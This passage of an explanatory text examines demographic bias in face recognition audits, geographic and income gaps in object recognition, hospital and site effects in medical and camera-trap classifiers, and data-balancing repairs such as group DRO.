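Companies seldom publish the training samples behind the face recognition systems they sell, so outside auditors cannot repeat the experiments that changed only the training mix. Auditors can instead run the finished system on photographs of people whose identity and group they know, and count its mistakes. Such audits cover products that police and border officers use, but the auditors have to infer the causes of any differences they find between groups.

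### From similarity scores to matches

When a system searches a database for a face, it compares the face with each stored template, gives each comparison a similarity score, and reports everyone whose score reaches a threshold its operator has chosen. The system misses the right person if their score is below the threshold, and produces a false match if somebody else's score reaches it. Raising the threshold makes false matches rarer but misses more common.

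Auditors measure the two kinds of mistake in separate searches. The false positive rate is how often a search for someone who is not in the database returns a match. The true positive rate is how often a search for someone who is in the database returns the right person.

Small differences in average similarity can produce large differences in the rate of false matches. Suppose that when a system compares two different people from the majority group, the scores follow a normal distribution with an average of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10. A threshold of 0.80 is five standard deviations above the average, and about one pair in 3.5 million reaches it. Suppose also that the faces of a minority group lie closer together in feature space, as they did in the 1991 simulations by O'Toole and colleagues, so that their scores average 0.40 with the same standard deviation. The threshold is then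 four standard deviations above the average, and about one pair in 32,000 reaches it, which makes false matches about 110 times as common as in the majority group.

A search multiplies the risk. If a fraction f of pairs match falsely and the database holds N people from the same group, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − f)^N

With 10,000 people, that is 0.3% for the majority group and 27% for the minority group. The formula assumes that the system compares the photograph with each person separately, which some search algorithms don't do.

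Crowding can also help a system find people. If two photographs of the same person score 0.10 higher as well, more of these pairs reach the threshold. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs public tests of face recognition, illustrates this in its slides *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), where one group has more false matches and fewer misses than another at the same threshold. A high true positive rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a system distinguishes a group's faces well. Different thresholds for different groups could even out the false matches, but systems normally use a single threshold because they can't adjust it to the person in the photograph.

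### Gender Shades and the first comparisons by region

Many discussions of bias in face recognition cite *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. The programs did best on men and on lighter-skinned people, and poorly on darker-skinned women. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) point out in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* that the study did not test face recognition. A gender classifier sorts faces into two categories, whereas a recognition system identifies individuals. A network could misclassify many women as male and still tell them apart from one another.

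Phillips and colleagues compared face recognition algorithms from Western countries and East Asia in *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms* (2011). They fused the scores of several algorithms from each region into one, then tested the two fused algorithms on pairs of Caucasian faces and pairs of East Asian faces. When the threshold was strict enough to make false matches rare, each fused algorithm was more accurate on the faces of its own region. Over the whole range of thresholds, both were more accurate on Caucasian faces, though the Western one had the larger advantage. The choice of threshold therefore affected the size of the other-race effect and, for the East Asian algorithm, its direction.

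The researchers did not control the algorithms' training data. A developer's location is a rough proxy for the mix of faces in that data, assuming developers in East Asia train on more East Asian faces.

### NIST's 2019 study

In a much larger NIST study, Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, from police mugshots, immigration and visa applications, and border crossings. Only the mugshots had race labels. For the other collections, the researchers used country of birth instead and limited the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

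False positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. Rates of missed matches usually differed by factors below 3. With good-quality application photographs, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. With mugshots, they were most common among American Indians. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men, and children and elderly people had more than middle-aged adults.

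Several algorithms developed in China reversed the East Asian disadvantage. They had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces. Grother and colleagues connect this with the 2011 finding and suggest that the make-up of the training data may matter.

But they did not test that suggestion. They trained no algorithms and state, "We did not make efforts to explain the technical reasons for the observed results."

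They also criticise a common way of comparing groups, in which researchers set a separate threshold for each group so that all have the same false positive rate, and then compare how often the system misses true matches. This is a reasonable way to measure how well a system could tell apart the faces within each group if it had the right threshold, but it hides the false matches that a single threshold would cause in real use.

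For a few search algorithms, including one from the French company Idemia, the researchers could detect no differences in false positives between the groups. A search, unlike a comparison of two photographs, can use the database to help correct the scores. In principle, an algorithm could detect that a face scores highly against an unusually large number of people and require a higher score before it reports a match.

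### The current NIST figures

NIST still tests new algorithms, and its *FRTE Demographics* describes how it tests them on pairs of photographs. The testers compare different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, and set each algorithm's threshold so that three in 100,000 comparisons overall produce a false match. They then calculate the false match rate for each of 50 groups, formed from five regions, five age ranges and two sexes. Matching the pairs matters because, in an experiment that Grother and colleagues cite, pairs of the same age, sex and race produced about 100 times as many false matches as random pairs.

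Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) summarises the results released on September 1, 2026. Among regional groups, 97.3% of the algorithms performed worst on West Africans, and 86.9% performed best on Eastern Europeans. Among age groups, 98.2% performed worst on people aged 65 to 99, and 98.8% of the algorithms performed worse on women than on men.

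The summary also gives a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if every group has the same false match rate and approaches 1 if one group has all the false matches. The median was 0.62, roughly what it would be if a fifth of the groups had four fifths of the false matches. The lowest was 0.25, which it would be if a fifth of the groups had 45% of them.

More accurate algorithms do not necessarily distribute false matches more evenly across groups. Innovatrics v17 tied for the fewest misses on mugshots and had a coefficient of 0.55, slightly better than the median. SenseTime v12, which was among the leaders on border photographs, had a coefficient of 0.73. Because the threshold fixes each algorithm's overall false match rate, the coefficient measures only how the false matches are distributed. A stricter threshold would reduce false matches in every group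 but might leave the distribution just as unequal.

### The UK police database

British police can search the custody photographs in the Police National Database for a face. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the database's algorithm, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID, in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The test subjects were 401 people, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets. The laboratory hid their images among about 180,000 custody photographs of other people. These photographs were divided equally among Asian, Black and white people and between women and men. "Asian" here means mainly people of Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi background, whereas the early comparisons by region concerned East Asians.

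Without a threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, so accuracy could hardly differ between groups. The groups did differ when a threshold was used. But a search without a threshold returns candidates even when the person is not in the database, and all of them are then wrong.

| Threshold | Asian: found | Black: found | White: found | Asian: false positives | Black: false positives | White: false positives |
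|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97.9% | 86.9% | 91.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 99.2% | 96.8% | 96.9% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 100.0% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black subjects was more than 100 times the rate for white subjects. The exact ratio is unreliable because the standard error of the rate for white subjects is as large as the rate itself, which suggests that the rate comes from a single person. But the difference between white subjects and the other two groups is far too large to be due to chance. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the algorithm found 98% of Asian subjects, 91% of white subjects and 87% of Black subjects. These differences were also statistically significant.

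The table suggests that the Asian and Black subjects had different problems. With a threshold of 0.85 for Asian subjects and 0.75 for white subjects, the algorithm would find about 99% of each group, with fewer false positives for Asian subjects (0.2% against 2.4%). It seems to separate Asian faces about as well as white ones but to give them higher scores, so a stricter threshold for Asian subjects would remove most of their disadvantage. A separate threshold would probably not be enough for Black subjects. At 0.85, the algorithm found 96.8% of them with 0.6% false positives, while at 0.80 it found more of the white subjects (98.7%) with fewer false positives (0.04%). These comparisons are based on small numbers of false positives.

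Differences within a racial group could be as large as those between groups. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The rate was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 to 76.

A false match in a police search mainly harms the person whose photograph is in the database, who may become a suspect. The National Physical Laboratory therefore also counted who appeared as the top wrong candidate at a threshold of 0.70. When the searches covered all groups equally, 37% of these candidates were Black women and 4% were white men, although the database held equal numbers of each. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to match arrest figures, Black women's share fell to 9% and white men's rose to 29%. It concluded that who the police search for can matter more than the algorithm's bias. Even after reweighting, Black women's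 share of the wrong candidates was well above their 1% share of arrests, while white men's was well below their 69%.

The police had to choose between false positives and missed matches before the laboratory published these results. According to a police inspectorate report described in Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* (2026), raising the threshold after the laboratory found the bias in 2024 reduced both false positives and successful matches. The National Police Chiefs' Council told chief constables about the change in November 2024, then lowered the threshold later that month after feedback from police. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces had complained of getting fewer potential suspects. The inspectors could not establish with certainty whether the bias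 had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

### A system that found Black people more often

Live face recognition compares people who walk past a camera with a watchlist. Essex Police uses an algorithm made by Corsight. Two tests of it published in March 2026 found a different pattern from the one in the police database at its strictest setting.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested the algorithm on videos from 2022 in which the same 401 people walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, usually ten times each. Corsight's thresholds run from 0 to 100 and are not comparable with Cognitec's. At a threshold of 55, which Essex Police uses, the algorithm recognised Black subjects on 90.8% of their walks, Asian subjects on 90.7% and white subjects on 87.6%. Black men had the highest rate (94.3%)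 and white men the lowest (86.5%). None of these differences was statistically significant.

At this threshold, a watchlist of 180,000 photographs produced seven false alerts, all involving the same three people, none of them white. These are too few to compare groups. At a threshold of 40, the differences were clear, with false positive rates of 7.0% for Black subjects, 3.3% for Asian subjects and 0.3% for white subjects. The system also found Black subjects significantly more often than white subjects at that setting (97.4% against 94.2%). Real watchlists are much smaller, and the laboratory expects false positives to fall in proportion to watchlist size.

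In the other test, University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past police vans in Chelmsford. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, report that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black participants correctly than other participants. Four of the six people it misidentified were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample. If each misidentified person had a one-in-four chance of being Black, at least four of the six would be Black about 4% of the time.

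The two tests differ greatly in overall accuracy. At the same threshold of 55, the system found 50.7% of the people on the watchlist in the Cambridge test, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, compared with 89% in the laboratory's test. The laboratory's result may be higher partly because it filmed on bright days, used reference photographs from the same day and asked people not to look down at their phones.

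Conditions also affected the comparison between groups. In the laboratory's test, the system recognised people on between 84% and 93% of walks, depending on the day. More Black subjects attended on the best day than on any other, which contributed to their higher recognition rate.

Essex Police stopped using the system after the Cambridge results, asked the supplier to improve it, and later decided to resume at the same threshold. The force's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) states that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identifications. That is hard to reconcile with the laboratory's results at lower thresholds, or with Chelmsford, where four of the six people falsely identified were Black. In *Equality impact assessment*, Jennings (2026) counts four false alerts among about 2.6 million faces scanned. That overall rate is very low, but the force's records cannot show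 whether it differs between groups without a count of how many people from each group walked past.

### Which causes fit the results?

An unrepresentative training sample is one of several possible causes, and the audits provide some evidence about each.

The reversal in Chinese algorithms is the best evidence that the training mix affects false matches. NIST gave every algorithm the same photographs, so lighting, hairstyles and the choice of people cannot explain why East Asian faces cause many false matches in some algorithms and few in others. The cause must lie in the algorithms. The training sample is an obvious candidate, but developers in China may also have designed their networks differently or tuned them for Chinese customers.

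The results for women and West Africans are less informative, because almost every algorithm had the same weakness. Nearly all developers may have too few West African faces, but a cause that affects all algorithms alike, such as something about the photographs, would produce the same result. In the experiments that balanced the training sample, accuracy was still unequal, and even untrained networks matched photographs of men more accurately than photographs of women.

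Lighting and exposure mainly affect misses. NIST explains that an underexposed photograph of a dark-skinned person, or an overexposed one of a fair-skinned person, loses detail and so looks less like other photographs of that person. In the 2019 study, Black people had the lowest rate of misses in mugshots, which photographers took with equipment set up to suit all races. In the lower-quality border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest rate. False matches, however, varied between groups even in high-quality photographs. NIST says one possible cause is having too few training examples of a group.

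Poor photographs can still cause false matches. Essex Police told its ethics advisers that most of its false alerts came from low-quality images on the watchlist, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025). The system now rejects such images.

The evidence on hair and make-up is weak. Jennings lists contouring make-up, headwear and women's more frequent changes of appearance among the factors that might affect accuracy, but does not test them. Changes of appearance should make two photographs of the same woman less alike and so cause misses. But in the police database test, the algorithm found slightly more of the women than of the men at the strictest threshold, although the difference was not significant. Similar hairstyles or make-up could also make different women look more alike. That might contribute to the high false positive rate for Black women, but nobody has measured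 this in these audits.

How often a system falsely matches people of a given age depends on the ages of the people in the database. In NIST's tests, which compare people with others in their own age group, the oldest people have the most false matches, but in the National Physical Laboratory's tests, people over 41 had very few. About three quarters of the laboratory's filler photographs showed people aged 40 or younger, so an older person had fewer similar faces to be mistaken for. The laboratory reports results by ethnicity and sex together, but not by ethnicity and age. If its Black subjects were younger than its white ones, age would account for part of the racial difference.

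The racial make-up of the database can have the same effect. In one of NIST's examples, the false positive rate for East Asian women is about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women. The database held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so the East Asian women had 3.4 times as many chances of a false match, and dividing by 3.4 leaves a factor of about 60. In another example, the rate for West African women is 19 times the Eastern European rate, although the database held only 10,675 West African women. Correcting for their smaller number raises the factor to about 50. These rough corrections assume that false matches are rare and nearly always involve women from the same region. Database size cannot explain the racial differences in the British tests, because the filler images were balanced by race and sex.

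The threshold determines which differences in the scores affect the results. In the police database, Black subjects were harder to find than white subjects at a threshold of 0.90 and slightly easier to find at 0.80. An auditor who reported only the true positive rate at one threshold could therefore conclude that the algorithm was biased against Black people or in their favour, depending on the threshold. A safe threshold for one algorithm is also not necessarily safe for another. Essex Police had planned to set its threshold at 0.6 or above to equalise false positives, but campaigners pointed out that the figure came from a test of a different company's algorithm.

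### Why the scores cannot identify the cause

An audit measures the scores that a finished network produces, and different training samples can lead to the same scores. If a system often confuses Black women with one another, its developer may have trained it on very few Black women, or on plenty of them but with many photographs labelled as the wrong person. The network could also have learned poor features from a large, correctly labelled set of photographs that were framed differently from those in the audit. More photographs of the same kind would help in the first case but might do little in the other two.

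Wilding and Booth mention "overtraining" on Black faces as a possible reason why Corsight's system found Black people more often. But if the system had learned to tell Black faces apart unusually well, we would expect fewer false matches among them, and both tests found signs of more. Higher scores for Black faces in general would explain both results, and these could have the opposite cause, a network that had seen too few Black faces. The testers had only the scores, so they could not check how many Black people were in the training sample, though the supplier could.

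Even a full count of the training sample would leave some doubt about whether its makeup causes the errors. Auditors could compare many algorithms to see whether false matches are more common in the groups with the fewest training examples, which would be better evidence than the developer's location. But developers who collect more African faces may also take more care with labels and exposure, or use better networks. To separate these influences, auditors would have to retrain the same network on a different mix of faces and repeat the audit with the same photographs. They would need the developer's training data as well as the finished system.

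## Field tests in new countries, hospitals and habitats

Soap, pneumonia and horses occur all over the world but look different from one home, hospital or habitat to another, so a classifier trained on examples from a few places may fail in others. Audits of face search could not show whether the training sample caused the errors they found. Researchers who test networks in new places more often know what the training sample contained, and some have changed it to see whether the errors go away.

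### Soap in Nepal

Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of household objects from 264 homes in 54 countries. It also lists each household's monthly income. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries, Misra and colleagues used 20,455 of the photographs, covering 117 kinds of object, to test five commercial recognition services and one network trained on public data. Each system made five guesses per photograph, and people judged whether any guess matched the label. On average, the systems were about 10 percentage points less accurate for households with incomes below $50 a month than for those with incomes above $3,500. They were about 15 points less accurate in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States.

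One photograph shows soap in a Nepalese household with an income of $288 a month. All six systems labelled it as food, such as cheese, bread or spam. For soap in a British home, the labels included "sink", "bathroom accessory" and, from one system, "soap dispenser". If most of the soap in a training sample comes in a dispenser next to a washbasin, the prototype for soap will be close to dispensers and taps. A photograph of a bare bar of soap shows neither, and the bar's shape and colour may put it closer to the prototype for cheese.

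DeVries and colleagues estimated where the photographs in ImageNet and two other standard training collections came from. Africa, India, China and Southeast Asia supplied far fewer than their populations would suggest. English search terms may add to the problem, because searching for "wedding" in Hindi brings up different pictures from searching in English. Geography isn't the whole explanation, because recognition accuracy rose with household income even among 2,221 photographs from India.

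Some of the errors come from the labels. A Dollar Street photograph from a poorer home may be labelled "refrigerators" but show pots and pans that the family uses to keep things cool. A system that answers "pot" has recognised the object, but its answer is marked wrong. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) presents new labels for Dollar Street that group objects by use and correct earlier mistakes.

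### What differs between the photographs

A network could do worse in poor homes because its training sample has fewer examples from them, because the objects look different there, or because the photographs are worse. Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these causes in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*. They chose three reference pictures for each kind of object, usually those a standard network had labelled correctly with the most confidence. Annotators then compared about 14,000 Dollar Street photographs with these references and marked differences in features such as colour, pose or background. The references are probably close to the network's prototypes, so the marks roughly describe how each photograph differs from a prototype.

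Annotators marked texture as different in 10.2% of photographs from low-income homes and 2.0% of those from high-income homes. CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, was 25.7 points less accurate for the low-income homes. Its errors there were most strongly associated with unusual texture, objects partly hidden behind others, and dark lighting. Across the networks tested, the accuracy gap between high- and low-income homes was about three times as large for the objects whose appearance varied most with income as for those whose appearance varied least.

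Accuracy had almost no correlation with image resolution and only a weak one with the number of training images for each kind of object. Poor photographs or a shortage of examples could still explain some of the errors. A high-resolution photograph can be too dark. A training sample can also contain thousands of pictures of soap but none from a poor home, so the number of soap pictures is weak evidence of whether any resemble the Nepalese bar.

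Some direct evidence suggests that texture matters. Gustafson and colleagues compared two networks trained on ImageNet photographs, a standard one and one trained to rely less on texture. On the low-income photographs with unusual texture, the standard network had the right label among its first five guesses 25.2% of the time and the other network 29.3%, so most of the errors remained.

The annotators also disputed the original labels of 18% of the photographs. The researchers showed these photographs to people from several countries to check whether outsiders had failed to recognise local objects. People from the region where the photograph was taken rejected the label 49% of the time, and people from elsewhere 47%. Many of the disputed labels therefore seem doubtful even to local people.

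### New photographs of stoves

Another approach is to collect photographs under the same rules everywhere. For *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid more than 4,500 people in six regions to photograph 40 kinds of object. Each photograph had to be well lit and sharp, with the object unobstructed and filling at least a quarter of the frame. They collected 61,940 photographs, with roughly equal numbers from each region for each kind of object.

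CLIP's accuracy was 85.8% on the European photographs and 78.7% on the African ones. Poor image quality is unlikely to explain much of this difference, given the rules. Gaps between regions were much larger for some objects. CLIP recognised 95% of stoves from the Americas but only 67% of those from East Asia, and 88% of European fences but only 60% of African ones.

The stoves in GeoDE vary more than those in ImageNet and look more used. Many of the African and Southeast Asian ones have only one or two burners, so a network that learned mostly from large cookers might fail to recognize them. The number of burners doesn't by itself explain the low figure for East Asia, and nobody varied it while keeping everything else the same.

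Ramaswamy and colleagues also changed the training sample. They kept a network's features fixed and trained a new last layer on 38,353 ImageNet photographs. Then they replaced 29,820 of these with the same number of GeoDE photographs and retrained the layer. They tested both versions of the layer on Dollar Street, which wasn't used to train either one.

| Object in Dollar Street | ImageNet only | ImageNet and GeoDE |
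|---|---|---|
| Hand soap | 49% | 65% |
| Light fixture | 36% | 63% |
| Cooking pot | 49% | 61% |
| Stove | 89% | 85% |
| Dustbin | 76% | 68% |
| Average | 60% | 69% |

The result for soap fits the idea that the prototype was in the wrong place. The features could already distinguish much of the soap, and new examples were enough to move the last layer's weights. Accuracy on stoves fell by 4 points, although the new stoves were more varied. It was already high, and the drop could be chance.

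The swap changed the style of the photographs as well as their geography. It replaced pictures from the web with snapshots that people took at home, and Dollar Street also shows objects in people's homes. In a further experiment, the researchers added photographs from one region at a time and measured accuracy there and in Europe. Accuracy rose in both places, but more in the region that supplied the photographs. The improvement in Europe probably comes partly from the change in style, while the extra improvement in the region itself is better evidence that local examples help.

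### Networks from 2025

Newer networks still do worse on photographs from poor homes. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a large network that learns from images without captions, and compares it with two earlier networks on photographs from households across different incomes and regions.

| Network | Low income | High income | Africa | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 | 59.7% | 86.6% | 65.9% | 85.6% |
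| DINOv2 | 67.4% | 90.5% | 74.0% | 89.7% |
| DINOv3 | 69.6% | 90.9% | 76.7% | 90.7% |

The income gap narrowed from 27 points to 21, but DINOv3 still makes more than three times as many errors on the low-income photographs as on the high-income ones.

*SigLIP 2* (2025) reports results for a family of networks trained on captions in many languages, as Pouget and colleagues had advised. The largest version recognised 95.7% of the objects in GeoDE but only 57.2% of those in Dollar Street. Dollar Street's doubtful labels and less controlled photographs probably account for part of this difference. GeoDE may also leave out the poorest homes, because its photographers needed a suitable phone and a connection to the company that hired them.

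The multilingual training seems to have taught SigLIP 2 more about places without helping it much in poor homes. After ten examples per region, one size of the network identified the region of a GeoDE photograph with 44.4% accuracy, compared with 36.2% for its predecessor. Its income gap on Dollar Street was 31.1 points, compared with 32.0. The developers also changed other parts of the training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the multilingual captions.

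### Pneumonia at another hospital

In medicine, a network can learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*. They trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and used X-rays from Indiana University as an outside test. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia than to one without, which is 0.5 for guessing.

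A network trained to detect pneumonia on scans from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new scans from the same two sites, but 0.815 on scans from Indiana. Another network could tell which site a scan came from more than 99.9% of the time. The site was a useful clue to pneumonia, because about 34% of the Mount Sinai scans showed it, compared with about 1% of the NIH scans. A program that ranked every Mount Sinai scan as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH scan, without using anything else in the image, would have an AUC of 0.861.

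The researchers then varied only how common pneumonia was at each training hospital. When it was equally common at both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new scans from the training hospitals. When it was ten times as common at one as at the other, the network did better on new scans from the training hospitals but no better in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the training mix caused part of the gap by making the hospital a spurious feature, like the grass in photos of cows.

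A network trained at only one hospital can't use differences between hospitals as a clue, but it can still fail elsewhere. The networks trained only on NIH scans or only on Mount Sinai scans did worse on scans from the other hospital than on new scans from their own. Neither did significantly worse on scans from Indiana, but that test included only about 40 scans with pneumonia and could easily have missed a moderate drop.

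Gustafson and colleagues cite a review which found that some programs for diagnosing COVID-19 relied on the font that a hospital printed on its scans. Skin images also vary by source, and the skin-lesion network of Alloula and colleagues did worse on images from a source missing from its training sample.

### Horses that became cows

Ecologists count animals with camera traps, which take photographs when something moves in front of them. At each new site, a network has to recognise the same species against different vegetation, at different distances and in different light. Liu and Burghardt (2026), in *Benchmarking NACTI Species Recognition in Long-Tailed Regimes*, tested how well networks do this, using a collection of 3.7 million North American photographs, more than half of them of domestic cows. They limited each of the 48 classes to 100,000 photographs, then divided the remaining 816,495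 at random into 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing.

The best network classified 99.40% of the random test photographs correctly. On three other collections, its accuracy for species that also appeared in the training sample was lower: 63.75% on Caltech, 52.55% on ENA and 35.71% on Missouri.

On ENA, the network recognised 88% of coyotes and 77% of black bears, but none of the 63 horses. It labelled 28 horses as domestic cows and 19 as red deer, both more common in the training sample. It also recognised none of the 427 wild turkeys, labelling 193 as "unidentified bird", which is correct but imprecise, and 113 as wild boar.

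Horses were rare in the training sample, and many of their photographs were blurry or showed an animal partly hidden. Many of the test photographs were infrared pictures taken at night or showed only part of the horse. The study therefore can't separate the effect of having few examples from the effect of a change in appearance or image quality. The answer "cow" also doesn't prove that the network was defaulting to common classes, because cows made up only about an eighth of the photographs after the limit of 100,000 was applied, and a horse looks more like a cow than like most of the other species. Training on equal numbers of cows and horses would help separate the effects of frequency and resemblance.

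Wild boar was one of the five most common classes in training, but the network recognised only 0.05% of wild boar in the Missouri photographs. Liu and Burghardt partly blame their training method, which gives rare classes more room in feature space at the expense of common ones. That may have contributed, but a network trained with an ordinary loss also did poorly, classifying only about a third of the Missouri photographs correctly overall. A score so close to zero could also mean that wild boar look very different in the two collections or that the labels don't match.

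### How the split hides the drop

The random test gave such a high score partly because camera traps take photographs in bursts. Suppose a camera takes three frames each time an animal passes, and each frame has an 80% chance of going into the training sample. A frame in the test set then has a 1 − 0.2², or 96%, chance that at least one of the other two frames is in the training sample. The network can classify the test frame correctly by matching it with an almost identical picture of the same animal in front of the same tree.

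Patil, Jain and Krishnan (2026), in *Beyond the Performance Illusion*, found the same problem in 10,209 frames from 288 drone videos. They compared the frames using features from a separate network, and counted a test frame as a near-duplicate if its cosine similarity to any training frame was above 0.95. Randomly splitting the frames into training and test sets produced many near-duplicates.

Their alternative keeps related images together. It works in four steps:

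1. Put all the frames from one video into a single group, if the source of each frame is known.
2. Average the features of the frames in each group.
3. Join groups whose averages are very similar.
4. Assign each joined group as a whole to one part of the split, while keeping the mix of classes in each part about the same.

This removed 98.5% of the near-duplicates. The researchers also tried the method on photographs of wheat from several parts of the world. The groups it found largely matched the regions, although it had no information about location.

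Which images to keep together when splitting the data depends on what the test is meant to measure. A split by burst tests whether the network can recognise another animal at a familiar camera, while a split by camera tests whether it can work at a new one. Neither tests whether it can work on another continent. In medicine, images are grouped by patient instead of by burst. The NIH collection has 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, so a random split by image would put X-rays from many of the same patients in both the training and test sets.

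A stricter split can also change the mix of classes, which can lower average accuracy even if the network does just as well on every class. This can't explain the drop on ENA, because all nine ENA species came from the less common classes, and the network was 99.22% accurate on those classes in the random test.

### Accuracy on the line

If accuracy on the original population predicts accuracy elsewhere, engineers can at least choose the best network without testing it in every new place. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many networks on pairs of test sets, one from the training population and one from a shifted population. For many kinds of shift, including camera traps at new locations, networks that were more accurate on the first set were usually more accurate on the second, and plotting the two accuracies against each other gave close to a straight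 line. The exceptions included tissue slides from a new hospital and some artificial changes to images.

Accuracy can drop in a new place even when the line is straight. If every network loses 30 points there, the best one at home can still be the best one there. The line is straightest on a probit scale, which converts each accuracy to a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2.

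Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, tested 44 chest X-ray networks, most of which they had trained on the NIH collection. On the probit scale, performance on NIH scans had a correlation of about 0.8 with performance on each of three outside collections, one of them from Vietnam, but only 0.45 with performance on a fourth, which tests for pneumonia alone. The weaker correlation probably reflects the difference between recognising pneumonia and recognising 14 conditions on average. It can't be due to a new hospital, because the X-rays in the fourth collection also come from NIH, with new labels from radiologists.

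Mahbub and Biswas also propose a score that needs no scans from the new hospital. They measure how much a network's output changes between two X-rays of the same patient, and divide this by the change between X-rays of different patients. A low ratio suggests that the network responds to the patient's condition more than to incidental differences between scans. The score predicted performance at the three outside hospitals about as well as performance at NIH did. It also correlated moderately with how far each network lay above or below the line.

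For household objects, accuracy on photographs from around the world rises linearly with ImageNet accuracy, but slowly. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, compared 98 networks and found that each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet was associated with a gain of about half a point on Dollar Street, compared with about 1.4 points on sketches and other standard tests of distribution shift. Accuracy on Dollar Street's European photographs rose almost twice as fast as on its African ones, so the gap between them was more than three times as large for the most accurate networks as for the least accurate. On GeoDE, accuracy improved at similar rates across regions.

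The gap in percentage points can be misleading, because it has to be small when a network recognises almost nothing or almost everything. On the probit scale, which adjusts for this, the income gap was 0.86 for SEERv2 and 0.82 for DINOv3. If it had stayed at 0.86, the gap in accuracy would still have shrunk from 27 points to about 23, because DINOv3's accuracy in rich homes was closer to 100%. We would therefore expect most of the drop from 27 points to 21 from a generally better network.

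The camera-trap study has a clearer exception. Liu and Burghardt trained networks with and without a schedule that reduces the training step size when progress stalls. The table shows the results for the loss function used in their best network.

| Training | Random test | ENA | Caltech | Missouri |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the schedule | 96.7% | 38.8% | 52.6% | 39.0% |
| With the schedule | 99.4% | 52.6% | 63.8% | 35.7% |

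The schedule raised accuracy by less than 3 points on the random test and by 11 to 14 points on two of the outside collections, but lowered it on the third. The researchers also tried the schedule with three other losses. It raised accuracy on the random test with all four losses, but on the Missouri photographs it raised accuracy with two and lowered it with the other two. An engineer could not have predicted from the random test alone whether the schedule would help on those photographs.

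## Trials of methods for repairing a biased classifier

When a test shows that a classifier fails on some group, engineers can change the training sample or the loss, retrain only the last layer, or give each category several prototypes. They can also move the prototypes during use, switch to another kind of classifier, or let the classifier return no answer for some inputs. Most successful repairs require someone to label at least some examples by group.

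### Changing the sample or the loss

The obvious repair, collecting more examples from the minority group, does not always work. A network recognised hand soap more often after Ramaswamy and colleagues added photographs from six regions in place of some of its training pictures. But when Gwilliam and colleagues doubled the share of Asian faces in the training data, the network did no better on pairs of Asian faces. Collecting more examples can also be expensive. Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, has 4,795 training pictures, and making its four groups equal would take another 9,197. An engineer could instead keep only 56 pictures from each group, for a total of 224.

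Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that discarding 95% of a sample works about as well as more elaborate methods. They tested the methods on Waterbirds, CelebA's photographs of blond and dark-haired celebrities, and two collections of text. In MultiNLI, a classifier decides whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and the spurious feature is words such as "never", which tend to appear in contradictions. In CivilComments, it decides whether an online comment is toxic, and the spurious feature is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims.

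The main rival to balancing is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues tested when they introduced Waterbirds. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group DRO minimises

the largest, over all groups g, of the average loss on the training examples of group g

In practice, training keeps giving more weight to whichever groups currently have the highest loss.

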